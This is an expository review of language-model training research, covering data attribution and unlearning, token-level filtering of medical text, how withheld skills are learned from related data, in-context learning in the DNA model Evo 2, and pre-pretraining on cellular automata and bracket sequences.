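The team checked the scores by unlearning, which means further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents. Unlearning the high-scoring documents on a topic lowered accuracy on SocialIQA by 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning random documents on the same topic. The extra drop was about 0.2 points on each of the knowledge tests, and on the social science test it could easily have been chance. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the high-scoring documents lowered accuracy slightly less than unlearning random ones. These results give the map some support for social reasoning but none for scientific reasoning.

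Part of the reason may be that the groups leave out the collection's code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles, which Matlin and colleagues did not sort because the categories were designed for web pages. These are among the sources one would most expect to teach scientific reasoning, and Ruis and colleagues had found code and mathematics heavily represented among their influential documents. A high average can also mislead, because a group may score highly per document and still supply very little of the model's training data. The largest group in the full collection is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest.

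Style is another possible explanation for the results. SocialIQA consists of short stories about ordinary people, while the other three tests read like exam papers. Conversational pages might score well on SocialIQA because their style is similar, whether or not they teach anything about motives. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions for pretraining data, describes the general problem that a document may score highly because it and the question share a feature that is only correlated with the one researchers care about.

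Retraining without the documents would settle many of these doubts, but it takes a lot of compute even for small studies. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models generalise grammar, checking the attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours.

### Training without medicine

Removing a whole subject before training avoids the approximations but gives a coarser answer. Developers are interested in this because they don't want models to learn things like how to make biological weapons. Small models can't do such things anyway, so in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology.

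Rathi and Radford filtered medical content by individual token as well as by whole document, because a page on another subject may contain a few medical words that a model can learn from. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from English web pages that quoted the odd French phrase. A small classifier judged whether each token in FineWeb-Edu was medical. In the stricter version, they replaced medical tokens with a marker and did not train the model to predict them. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters this way.

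To measure the damage, they calculated how much computation it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model, it was less than 1/7,000 of what the filtered model had used. When they removed whole documents instead, it was about 1/30. Both fractions shrank as the models grew.

After further training on multiple-choice questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other subjects. When they had to answer health questions in their own words, they usually wrote nonsense, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

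In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the token filtering on the same collection as a baseline for their own method. The table shows how much the filtering raised the loss on correct answers, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +2.39 | +0.80 | +0.16 |
| 224 million | +2.47 | +0.61 | −0.05 |
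| 521 million | +2.61 | +0.72 | +0.12 |
| 1.03 billion | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |

The repeat confirms that the damage falls mainly on medicine, but the damage to biology was between a quarter and a third as large, which is more than "slightly". The two results are compatible, because a model can give the right answer a lower probability and still rank it first. The damage to medicine also grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford had found. However, Glarou and Jaggi filtered 20% of tokens for the largest model and 15% for the others, which partly explains the last increase. When they removed whole documents instead, the damage to medical answers didn't grow with model size.

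Medical ability thus depended heavily on medical text. The strong cultural claim predicts this, and so does the weaker claim that data determine which abilities appear. Supporters of the predictive explanation can answer that predicting the text of a history book doesn't require knowledge of drug doses.

### What the remaining text teaches

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether models can learn an unsafe ability from harmless text that passes a filter. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) show experimentally that models can learn a good part of a withheld skill this way, at least when the skill is harmless.

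Marosi and Antal's clearest case is chess, where a player whose king is under attack is in check and must respond at once. They trained models on games in which no check occurred, then tested them on positions with a check. These models ranked the move the player actually made above every other legal reply in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games.

In a related experiment, the models could see replies to check in the text but were never trained to predict them. One with 64 million parameters was still fairly good at identifying the best legal replies, but it had not learned that it had to reply. It gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model.

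The model could have learned this skill from positions without a check, since players also avoid moves that would expose their own king to attack. When Marosi and Antal stopped training the model on such positions too, their estimate of how much the other text contributed to the skill fell by 63%. Leaving out random sets of positions reduced it by 33% or 19%. So the source of the skill in the data was a related habit rather than examples of the skill itself.

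#### Why the gap grows and still closes quickly

Marosi and Antal express the contribution of the other text as a number, τ, measured relative to what the skill's own examples add. If a model trains on only a fraction f of those examples, then at the same general level of progress

odds with a fraction f / odds with all examples = (f + τ)/(1 + τ)

where the odds are those of a legal reply to a check. Early in training, τ was about 0.155. A model with no examples (f = 0) therefore had 0.155/1.155, or about 13%, of the normal model's odds. Later τ fell to about 0.0145, and the figure fell to 1.4%. The normal model pulls ahead as both improve, which explains why filtering seemed more damaging in Rathi and Radford's larger models. The formula worked for chess and for one kind of fact. For most of the other skills, Marosi and Antal had to fit extra numbers to the results.

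The missing skill nevertheless became easier to learn. When Marosi and Antal restored the replies to check late in training, the models needed less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed to reach the same level, or 3% to 7.5% counting a short warm-up. The trained models weren't simply faster at learning everything. A new model learned an artificial rule, which swapped the labels of the correct moves, as easily as the real one, but the trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the artificial rule.

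A test score can completely hide this kind of readiness. One model of chemical formulas had never been trained to write the digit that closes a ring, and it gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. After two training steps with the digits restored, the probability was 0.36.

The new learning could also be narrow. Marosi and Antal trained a chess model on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player can't block with another piece. The model's probability of a legal reply to other knight checks rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39% to 35%. Training on examples of blocking raised it to 89%, which suggests that answering a check was at least two separate skills for the model.

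A chess model that had learned to respond to checks and then unlearned it recovered most of the skill within 12 training steps, without seeing the relevant examples again. The same training barely changed a model that had never had the skill. Unlearning seems to leave much of an ability in place, so the small drops in accuracy after unlearning in Matlin and colleagues' test can't show how a model would have turned out without the documents.

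### Are facts easier to remove than methods?

One might expect filtering to remove facts more easily than methods, because a fact may appear in a few documents and a method in a great many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, which gives this some support. The contrast that Ruis and colleagues found between facts and sums also fits, but imperfectly, because for their larger model the top-ranked documents held a slightly bigger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. They suggest that a fact may have to appear many times in training before a model memorises it.

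Marosi and Antal tested factual knowledge directly by training 7-billion-parameter models on web text without ever training them to predict a capital city soon after the name of its country. When they added this training at the end, two models needed only 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens that a new model needed to give the right capital a probability of 20%. For these models, a false list that assigned the capitals to the wrong countries took 12 times as many tokens to learn as the true one. For a new model, the false list was barely harder to learn.

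The models had evidently learned much of the geography from other text. Reports about the French government constantly mention Paris, so a model can connect the two without ever reading that Paris is the capital. The date the Beinecke Library opened is also a fact, but other documents contain far fewer clues to it. The amount of related evidence elsewhere in the data may therefore matter more than whether we call a piece of knowledge a fact or a method.

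Programming falls somewhere in between, since its languages have a lot in common. Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust from the training text of another 7-billion-parameter model. The Rust functions this model wrote compiled 18% of the time, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. Its remaining ability presumably came partly from other languages and partly from the 3% of Rust documents left in. After they restored the full text for a further 13% of the training, the model reached 37%, and the unfiltered one was at 41%.

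Medicine requires both remembering facts, such as which drugs treat a disease, and reasoning from symptoms to a cause, and the experiments so far can't separate the two. Rathi and Radford used a classifier to find medical knowledge, and they acknowledge that it may have missed tokens that teach medical skills in less obvious ways. A model with no information about bone cysts will fail a question about them however well it reasons. To test the reasoning separately, researchers could give the filtered model the relevant facts in the prompt and see whether it can make a diagnosis from them.

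## In-context learning in a model trained on DNA

That test would work only if the filtered model can learn from its prompt. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example of in-context learning: "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", which a good model continues with "Cairo". The prompt doesn't state that the task is to name capitals, so the model has to infer this from two examples and then supply an answer that appears in neither.

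In-context learning is the standard example of an ability that language models aren't explicitly trained for. Before GPT-3, researchers who wanted a network to learn from a few examples trained it specifically for that. They gave it many small sets of labelled items and changed the labels from set to set, so the network could succeed only by using the examples in the current set. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token, yet it also learned from examples. Reizinger and colleagues proved that a low loss doesn't guarantee this ability, so something else must help produce it.

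### Bursts of rare characters

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) made the first strong case that in-context learning depends on the training data. They started from two features of language. Most words are rare, and words come in bursts, so a surname that most books never mention may appear on every page of one book.

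To vary these features separately, the team replaced text with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each training sequence gave a small transformer eight images, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth image whose label it had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight. A second character appeared three times as well, so that the model could not just give the most common label. In the other sequences, the characters were random.

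A model could therefore predict the labels in bursty sequences either by memorising the label of every character or by finding the matching character among the eight and copying its label. Both methods give the right answer, so neither has a lower loss. To find out which one a model had learned, the team showed it two characters that were not in the training data, with four examples of each, and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random. A model that had only memorised labels would have to guess, which scores 50%.

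Accuracy on this test rose with the share of bursty sequences. When 90% of the sequences were bursty, accuracy also rose as the number of characters increased from 100 to 1,600, and again when the team increased it to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the images. In-context learning needed both bursts and a large number of rare characters. It was also stronger when a character could have several labels but kept only one within a sequence, much as a word with several meanings usually keeps one meaning within a text.

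The models that learned from context were poor at remembering labels, whereas language models can do both. Chan and colleagues got both abilities in one model by making some characters far more common than others, according to

p(r) ∝ 1/r^α

where r is a character's rank, with 1 for the most common. If α is 0, all characters are equally common, and the model learned only from context. If α is 3, the three most common characters make up 97% of the data, and in-context learning disappeared. Both abilities were strong at α = 1, where the second character is half as common as the first and the third is a third as common. Words in natural languages follow roughly this pattern, although the team warns that the best value may depend on the training setup.

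All these runs used the same objective, so the objective can't explain why some models learned from context and others didn't. Architecture also mattered. Two older kinds of network, which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running memory of it, never beat chance in 60 runs on the same data.

The models were tiny, though, with under a million parameters, and a bursty sequence already looks a lot like the test. The experiment shows that such data can produce in-context learning, but not that the same features produced it in GPT-3. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) attributes the ability to a more specific feature of text, pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow the same template. If only human writing had the right kind of structure, in-context learning would still come from human culture.

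### One hundred rules in two alphabets

People didn't write genomes, so researchers can use a model trained on DNA to test whether in-context learning requires human-written text. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025), Breslow, Mishra and colleagues tested Evo 2, a family of models trained to predict the next nucleotide in a DNA sequence (A, C, G or T). The training data contained about 9 trillion nucleotides, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). The team compared Evo 2 with the base models of Qwen3, which were trained on 36 trillion tokens of text. Training took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for the largest Evo 2 model and about 3.2 × 10²⁴ for the largest Qwen3 model tested.

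Breslow and colleagues used strings of eight bits because a test in English or biology would have been unfair. They compiled 100 rules that turn one string into another, 30 of them basic and 70 made by applying two basic rules in a row. One rule reverses the string, another flips every bit, and another fills the string with whichever bit is more common. A model received between 1 and 128 examples of a rule, followed by a new string, and had to write all eight bits of the answer correctly.

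For each trial, the team chose two random digits to stand for 0 and 1 in Qwen3's prompt and a third to separate the examples. For Evo 2 they did the same with nucleotides. Breslow and colleagues illustrate the two encodings with four-bit strings:

| | Qwen3 | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1113 3111 6 | AAAT TAAA G |
| Example 2 | 1311 1131 6 | ATAA AATA G |
| Example 3 | 3331 1333 6 | TTTA ATTT G |
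| New string | 1133 ? | AATT ? |

Reversing each string and moving its last symbol to the front both fit all three examples. Reversing would make the answers 3311 and TTAA, while moving the last symbol would make them 3113 and TAAT. A model can therefore reason well from a few examples and still get the wrong answer. Breslow and colleagues found that Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model made mistakes of this kind at a rate of 16% with one example and less than 1% with eight.

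### More examples, better answers

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the 100 rules with eight trials each. The standard errors are between 2 and 4 points.

| Model | Parameters | 1 example | 8 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 13.4 | 19.5 | 16.8 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 13.1 | 16.4 | 20.4 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 13.5 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 29.4 |
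| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 13.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 14.0 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 33.8 |
| Evo 2 | 1 billion | 13.1 | 18.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Evo 2 | 7 billion | 14.5 | 22.6 | 29.8 | 41.0 |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 15.0 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 41.1 |

In both families, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. Each doubling added about 3.7 points for the largest Evo 2 model and 2.8 for the largest Qwen3 model. Larger Qwen3 models gained more from extra examples than smaller ones. Evo 2 improved between 1 and 7 billion parameters but hardly at all beyond that.

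A model could get some answers right without learning any rule, since about a quarter of the correct answers were all zeros or all ones. Breslow and colleagues therefore compared the models with a baseline that always guesses the most common output among the examples. With one example, Evo 2 did much worse than this baseline, but the models improved with more examples while the baseline did not. The largest Evo 2 model was significantly ahead from 16 examples, the middle one from 32 and the smallest from 64. The smallest Qwen3 model was not significantly ahead even with 128 examples, which is the number the other Qwen3 models needed.

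### Which rules each family learned

The averages hide large differences between rules. These are the scores of the largest model in each family with 128 examples:

| Rule | Evo 2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the string unchanged | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Flip every bit | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flip every bit, then set the left half to zeros | 87.5% | 25% |
| Set all bits to the last bit, then shift right | 50% | 100% |
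| Keep only the two end bits, then shift right | 62.5% | 87.5% |

Qwen3 also did better than Evo 2 on rules that depend on a count, such as whether the number of ones is odd. Breslow and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 is weak at shifts because DNA rarely shifts by a single letter, since such a shift can ruin a whole protein. This explanation is a guess. The scores are also imprecise, because each rule had only eight trials and one lucky answer adds 12.5 percentage points.

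The results also varied with how many of the eight input bits affect the output. Both models were nearly perfect on rules where no bits do, and about equal where one does. Evo 2 was ahead from two bits on. Qwen3 had dropped below 20% by four bits, while Evo 2 declined more gradually, and their scores were close again at eight bits, near 20%.

A model can get many of the easier rules right by copying. When the prompt contains 128 of the 256 possible strings and the rule depends on four bits or fewer, the prompt almost certainly includes another string with the same relevant bits, and therefore the same output. The model only has to find that example and copy its output. But flipping every bit gives each string a different output, so the right answer can't be the output of any example in the prompt. Evo 2 got this rule right in five out of eight trials, while a random guess would be right once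 in 256. It must have pieced the answer together from several examples or applied the rule itself.

Breslow and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 model on a biological task. The task was to classify whether a stretch of human DNA was a promoter, a region where a cell starts to read a gene. They left out promoters with an obvious marker and used runs of randomly chosen nucleotides as the labels. Accuracy rose from 48.2% with one example to 63.6% with 16 and 68.6% with 256. When the team shuffled the labels of the 16 examples, accuracy fell to 50.2%, about the level of chance. Evo 2 may have learned about promoters in training, but it had to learn from the prompt which label meant "promoter".

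### Why context lowers the loss

Next-token prediction can reward in-context learning without making it an explicit goal. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses a common probe that makes this easy to see, a sequence of random tokens repeated once. No model can predict the first half, but one that detects the repetition can predict nearly all of the second.

If the four DNA letters are equally likely, a model has a loss of 2 bits on each unpredictable letter. Suppose a random stretch of 100 letters occurs twice. A model that doesn't use the context has a loss of 400 bits over the two copies, while a model that uses the first copy to predict the second has a loss of little more than 200 bits.

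Biological repeats are often inexact because mutations build up in each copy. Say that one letter in ten has changed, with equal probability, to one of the other three. The best prediction gives the copied letter a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 1/30. The average loss per letter is then

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ 30 ≈ 0.63 bits

which is still less than a third of 2 bits. The same reasoning applies to any regular relation between an earlier stretch and a later one. If the second stretch is the first one backwards, a model that works this out after a few letters can predict the rest cheaply.

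Genomes do contain such relations. A pairs with T and C with G across the two strands of DNA, and some stretches are followed by their paired letters in reverse order. Evo 2 may have learned from these relations how to swap one letter for another, as flipping every bit requires. If so, it should flip bits more accurately when the two letters in the prompt form a natural pair, as they would in about a third of the trials.

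#### The heads that copy

In transformers, much of the copying depends on induction heads. These are attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. A head in the first layer records at each position which token came before it, so the position of B also carries a record of A. When A appears again, a head in the second layer uses that record to locate B and raises its probability.

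These heads appear abruptly during training, at the same time as in-context learning sharply improves, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off these heads left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters no better than chance at predicting artificial sequences from context. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

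Training on biological data can also produce induction heads. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) found them in two protein models trained to fill in hidden amino acids rather than predict the next one. The models restored a hidden amino acid in at least 99% of exact repeats and 79% of mutated ones. They also used neurons that respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids, which often replace one another during evolution. Nobody has yet established whether Evo 2 uses induction heads for the bit-string rules.

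#### Beyond copying

Induction heads could explain how a model finds a matching example, but not how it names Cairo or flips a string it has never seen. One hypothesis is that models learn to copy first, and the other kinds of in-context learning develop from copying. Şahin and colleagues tested this by training two language models with a billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. They excluded from one model's loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total, so that model read those tokens but wasn't trained to predict them.

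After 5,000 training steps, this model completed repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the normal model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect. Yet at the end of training, the two models did about equally well on 34 tasks like the capitals task, averaging 19.5% and 20.6%. When none of the examples in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the model with less reason to copy scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%.

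So a strong reward for copying isn't necessary for the more interesting kind of in-context learning, and copying can even interfere with it. But the experiment weakened induction heads without removing them, so a little copying may still be needed. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) found a related change over the training of OLMo-2-7B. The direct contribution of the heads that favour copying peaked after 9 billion tokens and had fallen by more than 85% by 336 billion.

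This is relevant to Evo 2 because its developers reduced the weight of highly repetitive DNA in the loss. *PlantCAD2*, a DNA model for flowering plants, also does this, counting each letter in such regions a tenth as much as letters elsewhere. If Evo 2 acquired in-context learning from copying within genomes, it did so despite this reduction, or through repeats that the developers' software didn't mark.

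Genomes also have other kinds of structure. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* notes that genes with related functions sit close together in bacteria and other simple organisms, so one gene is a clue to what the next one does. A model can therefore predict the rest of a region better if it infers the region's function from the first few genes.

### What Evo 2 rules out

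Evo 2 learned to infer rules from examples although no person wrote its training data, so human culture is not necessary for in-context learning, contrary to the strong cultural claim. Supporters of the cultural explanation can still argue that the skill is of little use by itself. Evo 2 could not answer "Cairo", because that also requires knowing the capital of Egypt, which language models learn from people.

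The skill is also limited. The best score was 41%, on rules that a short computer program can carry out. The result doesn't show whether a genomic model could learn anything as complicated as a new language from its prompt.

Evo 2's lead over Qwen3 does not show that training on DNA works better than training on text, because the format suited a model whose whole vocabulary is a few letters. Qwen3 had to treat familiar digits as arbitrary symbols, and nothing marked where an input ended and its output began. It easily learns to copy a string when arrows and line breaks separate the examples, and its scores jumped when the team used real zeros and ones. But using real zeros and ones let it draw on binary strings from its pretraining, which would have made the comparison unfair to Evo 2. Breslow and colleagues regard their result as proof that in-context learning exists in Evo 2, not as a ranking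 of the models.

The two families also differ in architecture. Qwen3 is an ordinary transformer, while Evo 2 combines attention with convolutions, which process short stretches of neighbouring letters. Chan and colleagues' recurrent networks failed where transformers succeeded, so architecture could account for part of the difference between the families.

Breslow and colleagues conclude that in-context learning comes from large-scale prediction of any data rich in patterns, which fits the predictive explanation. The qualification "rich in patterns" matters because, in Chan and colleagues' experiments, the same objective and the same transformer produced no in-context learning when the data lacked bursts or rare items, as expected under the weak data claim. The equivalent test for DNA would be to train a copy of Evo 2 on genomes with shuffled letters, which would keep the frequency of each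 letter but destroy the repeats and the order of the genes. That would be expensive at Evo 2's scale, and it would remove every kind of structure at once. Researchers could control the structure more finely by using sequences that a computer generates from known rules.

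## Training on cellular automata before text

Computer-generated sequences have no author and no subject, so anything a model gains from them must come from their structure. To test whether the gain carries over to language, researchers train a model on these sequences and then on ordinary text, and compare it with a model trained only on text. They call the first stage pre-pretraining.

Training on cellular automata before text rests on the hypothesis that text makes good training data more because of its structure than its meaning. A novel brings back a character from three chapters earlier, a program closes the brackets it has opened, and a proof relies on a definition from its first page. A model must track such links to predict text well, whatever the text is about. If learning to track them is most of what a model gains from pretraining, meaningless sequences with similar links should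 teach it too. Lee, Han and colleagues proposed and tested this hypothesis in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (March 2026).

### From grids to tokens

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that changes in steps. At each step, the same rule determines every cell's new value from its current value and its neighbours' values. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, cells are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

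Lee and colleagues used a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each with one of ten values. Each rule was a tiny, untrained neural network with random weights that computed a cell's next value from the values of that cell and its eight neighbours. Drawing new random weights produces a new rule, so the supply is practically unlimited. Under many random rules, the grid soon freezes or repeats itself, so the team compressed every sequence with gzip, a common file-compression program, and kept only those that stayed above half their original size.

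To turn a grid into tokens, they cut it into 36 blocks of two by two cells. Four cells with ten possible values each can form 10,000 different blocks, and each block is a token. A block with 3 and 1 in its top row and 4 and 1 in its bottom row, for example, is token number

3 + 1 × 10 + 4 × 100 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,413

Each grid takes up 38 tokens, including a marker at its start and another at its end. A training sequence of 1,024 tokens holds about 27 grids, one after another, and the model trains on it with the same next-token loss as for text.

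### A new rule for every sequence

The first grid is random, so no model can predict it, and the loss on it is about 13.3 bits per token. Nearly everything after it follows from the previous grid and the rule. Each sequence has its own rule, so storing one in the weights doesn't help, and the model has to work out the rule from earlier grids in the sequence.

The 26 steps between those 27 grids each show what happened to 144 cells, giving the model 3,744 examples of the rule. But there are a billion possible combinations of a cell and its eight neighbours, so the examples often won't include an exact match, and the model does better if it can infer the general form of the rule. This is in-context learning, and almost all of the training data here requires it. In ordinary text, a model can often rely on familiar associations instead, such as "France" with "Paris", but automata don't provide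 any.

### Up to 6% lower perplexity

After training a model on 164 million automaton tokens, Lee and colleagues discarded the parts that depend on its vocabulary, kept the rest, and then trained the model on web pages, mathematics or code. They report the results as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token. A model with a loss of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, so it is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

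A model with 1.6 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 14.66 when trained only on web text and 13.82, or 5.7% lower, when trained on automata first. The corresponding loss was about 2% lower, at 3.79 bits instead of 3.87. The gains on mathematics and code were 4% to 5%. A model with 3 billion parameters gained about 6% and matched the final perplexity of its text-only counterpart 1.6 times faster, even counting the automaton tokens. A model with 400 million parameters had the largest gain, 8.6%.

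Extra training of any kind might have helped, so the team also tried an extra stage of web text. Using the same number of tokens made almost no difference, and using ten times as many still left the model about 5% behind the one that had started with automata.

The gains on reasoning tests were mostly small. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. The share solved on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. Models trained first on sequences of matching brackets scored 37.4% at pass@32, too close to 37.9% to distinguish the two methods. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, training on automata first raised the score from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts but didn't raise it with one. On HumanEval's programming problems, the difference from the text-only model was not statistically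 significant.

Most of the benefit was in the attention layers. Lee and colleagues found that resetting these layers to random weights before the text stage removed more of the models' advantage than resetting any other part. The models trained on automata also had 22 times as many heads that behaved like induction heads as untrained models. This shows that automata can teach a model to look back for matching patterns, though not necessarily better than text does, since text also produces induction heads.

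### A better start for the text-only model

In October 2026, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues reported in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* that much of the advantage came from comparison with a weak baseline. They repeated the experiment with a 400-million-parameter model, using Lee and colleagues' code, and found a gain of 5.4%, compared with the original 8.6%. They attribute the difference to details of the original setup that they had to guess.

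Before training, software fills the model with random numbers, including a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. Lee and colleagues had drawn the embeddings with a standard deviation of 1 and most other weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. Stern and colleagues then used 0.02 for the embeddings too. This change alone lowered the text-only model's perplexity by 9.0%, compared with 5.4% for training on automata first with the original embedding values. When both models used the smaller starting values, the one trained on automata first did no better than the text-only model.

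The automaton stage may have adapted the rest of the network to embeddings that were too large. It can't have corrected the embeddings, because the software replaces them before the text stage. Lee and colleagues had considered whether better starting weights alone explained their result. They tried two kinds of starting weights that require no training, one of which copied simple statistics from an automaton-trained model. Neither lowered perplexity by as much as half a percent. But they hadn't tried the change that Stern and colleagues made.

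This repeat also has a weakness, which is that the team didn't look for the best number of automaton tokens under the new initialisation. They did so in a further experiment with 336 million parameters, where automata or brackets were added to a fixed amount of text rather than replacing any of it. With 50 million or 100 million text tokens, roughly the amount of language a person may learn from, both kinds of artificial data helped even when the text-only model had its best initialisation. With 1 billion text tokens, the gain disappeared under the initialisation that worked best for every method but persisted under the two worse ones, so a team that tried only those two would have concluded that automata still help.

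### Equal compute

Because developers have limited budgets, Stern and colleagues also held total computation fixed and gave 1% to 10% of it to the artificial data. They tried brackets, automata, code and a language they designed, in which the model has to recall the values of names defined earlier in a document. The table shows some of the results when text was plentiful, measured as loss in bits per byte of web text.

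| First stage | 10¹⁸ operations | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| Other web text, 5% | 0.9804 | 0.9238 | 0.8735 |
| Automata, 1% | 0.9803 | 0.9239 | 0.8751 |
| Automata, 5% | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
| Brackets, 1% | 0.9802 | 0.9248 | 0.8765 |
| Brackets, 5% | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |

The differences are tiny, but we can estimate how much the automata helped. Stern and colleagues fit the loss with the formula A/C^α, where C is the amount of computation. Tripling C from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 9 × 10¹⁸ lowered the text-only loss from 0.9234 to 0.8733, which gives an α of about 0.05. With 5% less computation than the larger run, a text-only model should have a loss 0.95^(−0.05) ≈ 1.0026 times as high, or about 0.8756. The model that used that 5% for automata had a loss of 0.8765. By this estimate, training on automata was no better than skipping the first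 5% of the run.

Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, repeating them more times lowered the loss more than using any of the computation on artificial data. In the longest runs, which trained models with 881 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, neither automata nor brackets improved the loss or the average score on 22 standard tests.

The few exceptions were test scores at the smallest budgets. At 10¹⁸ operations, for instance, training first on the recall language raised the average on those 22 tests from 0.088 to as much as 0.108. Training first on ordinary web text raised it to 0.106, so the improvement probably had little to do with the data being artificial.

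### What the models forget

Stern and colleagues suspect that the first stage fails because models don't keep what they learn in it. They gave a model one vocabulary for both stages so they could keep measuring its loss on automata after the switch to text. That loss began to rise immediately. Brackets and code showed the same pattern. When they instead mixed the same amount of artificial data into every batch, the models kept improving on it, but their loss on text didn't improve significantly in every case.

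A rising loss is weak evidence that a model has lost a skill. A model that is no longer trained on automaton tokens learns to give them low probabilities, which raises its loss on automata even if it can still infer the rules. Stern and colleagues reply that the models also got worse at code, which shares most of its tokens with ordinary text. But a model can score poorly and still largely retain a skill, as Marosi and Antal's chess models did. Briefly retraining the models on automata could settle this by showing whether they recover faster than a new model learns.

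### Two studies that found lasting gains

In *Logic Before Language* (August 2026), Cheng, Aletras and Valentino used logical derivations instead of automata. They collected 247 rules of inference, such as deriving Q from P and "if P then Q", and used a program to chain them into longer arguments. The program renamed the symbols at random so that a model couldn't rely on particular letters. The model received the premises, the steps so far and the goal, and had to write the next step. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of this data, then on about 100 billion tokens of text.

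The logic model's final perplexity was 11.07, compared with 11.18 for a text-only model, a difference of 1%. The bracket model did equally well. On 17 small language tasks, such as changing the form of a word, the logic model averaged 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the text-only model and 80.3% for the bracket model. It also reached 80% with 36 billion fewer text tokens than the text-only model.

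A saving of 36 billion tokens is far more than the logic stage used, so the objection about equal compute has little force here. The other objections still apply. Cheng and colleagues ran each condition once, did not try different initialisations and had no control that started with extra text. They also kept only tasks on which at least one model with an artificial first stage reached 80%. The average would therefore exclude any task on which only the text-only model reached that score. The ten-point lead is large enough to justify repeating the experiment, but it could be partly due to chance, the choice of tasks or a poor start for the text-only model.

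In September, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) published a larger study, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters, mostly on 21 billion tokens of text but sometimes on up to 100 billion. The first stage of training used about a billion tokens, usually of brackets. Across three model sizes and four mixtures of training text, brackets raised the average score on ten tests in 11 of the 12 combinations. The average gain ranged from 0.8 to 1.4 points by model size. Automata, which they tried only with 3 billion parameters, raised the average score by 1.2 points. At 7 billion parameters, the gain from brackets fell to 0.6 points.

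Yamaguchi and colleagues found that models trained on brackets before text were better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text. The models were not consistently better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, although earlier researchers had thought that brackets teach something like grammar, since sentences also nest inside one another. Yamaguchi and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from learning to find a specific earlier position. To predict a closing bracket, a model must find its opening bracket, and to predict an automaton cell, it must find the same place in the previous grid.

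A different artificial task, copying a sequence without its duplicates, lowered the average score by 7.2 points. A model can do this task by tracking which tokens have occurred, without tracking their positions. The contrast fits the explanation, but one harmful task is weak evidence for it. When the team repeated their main comparison with two new random seeds, the noun-list result also reversed for one of them.

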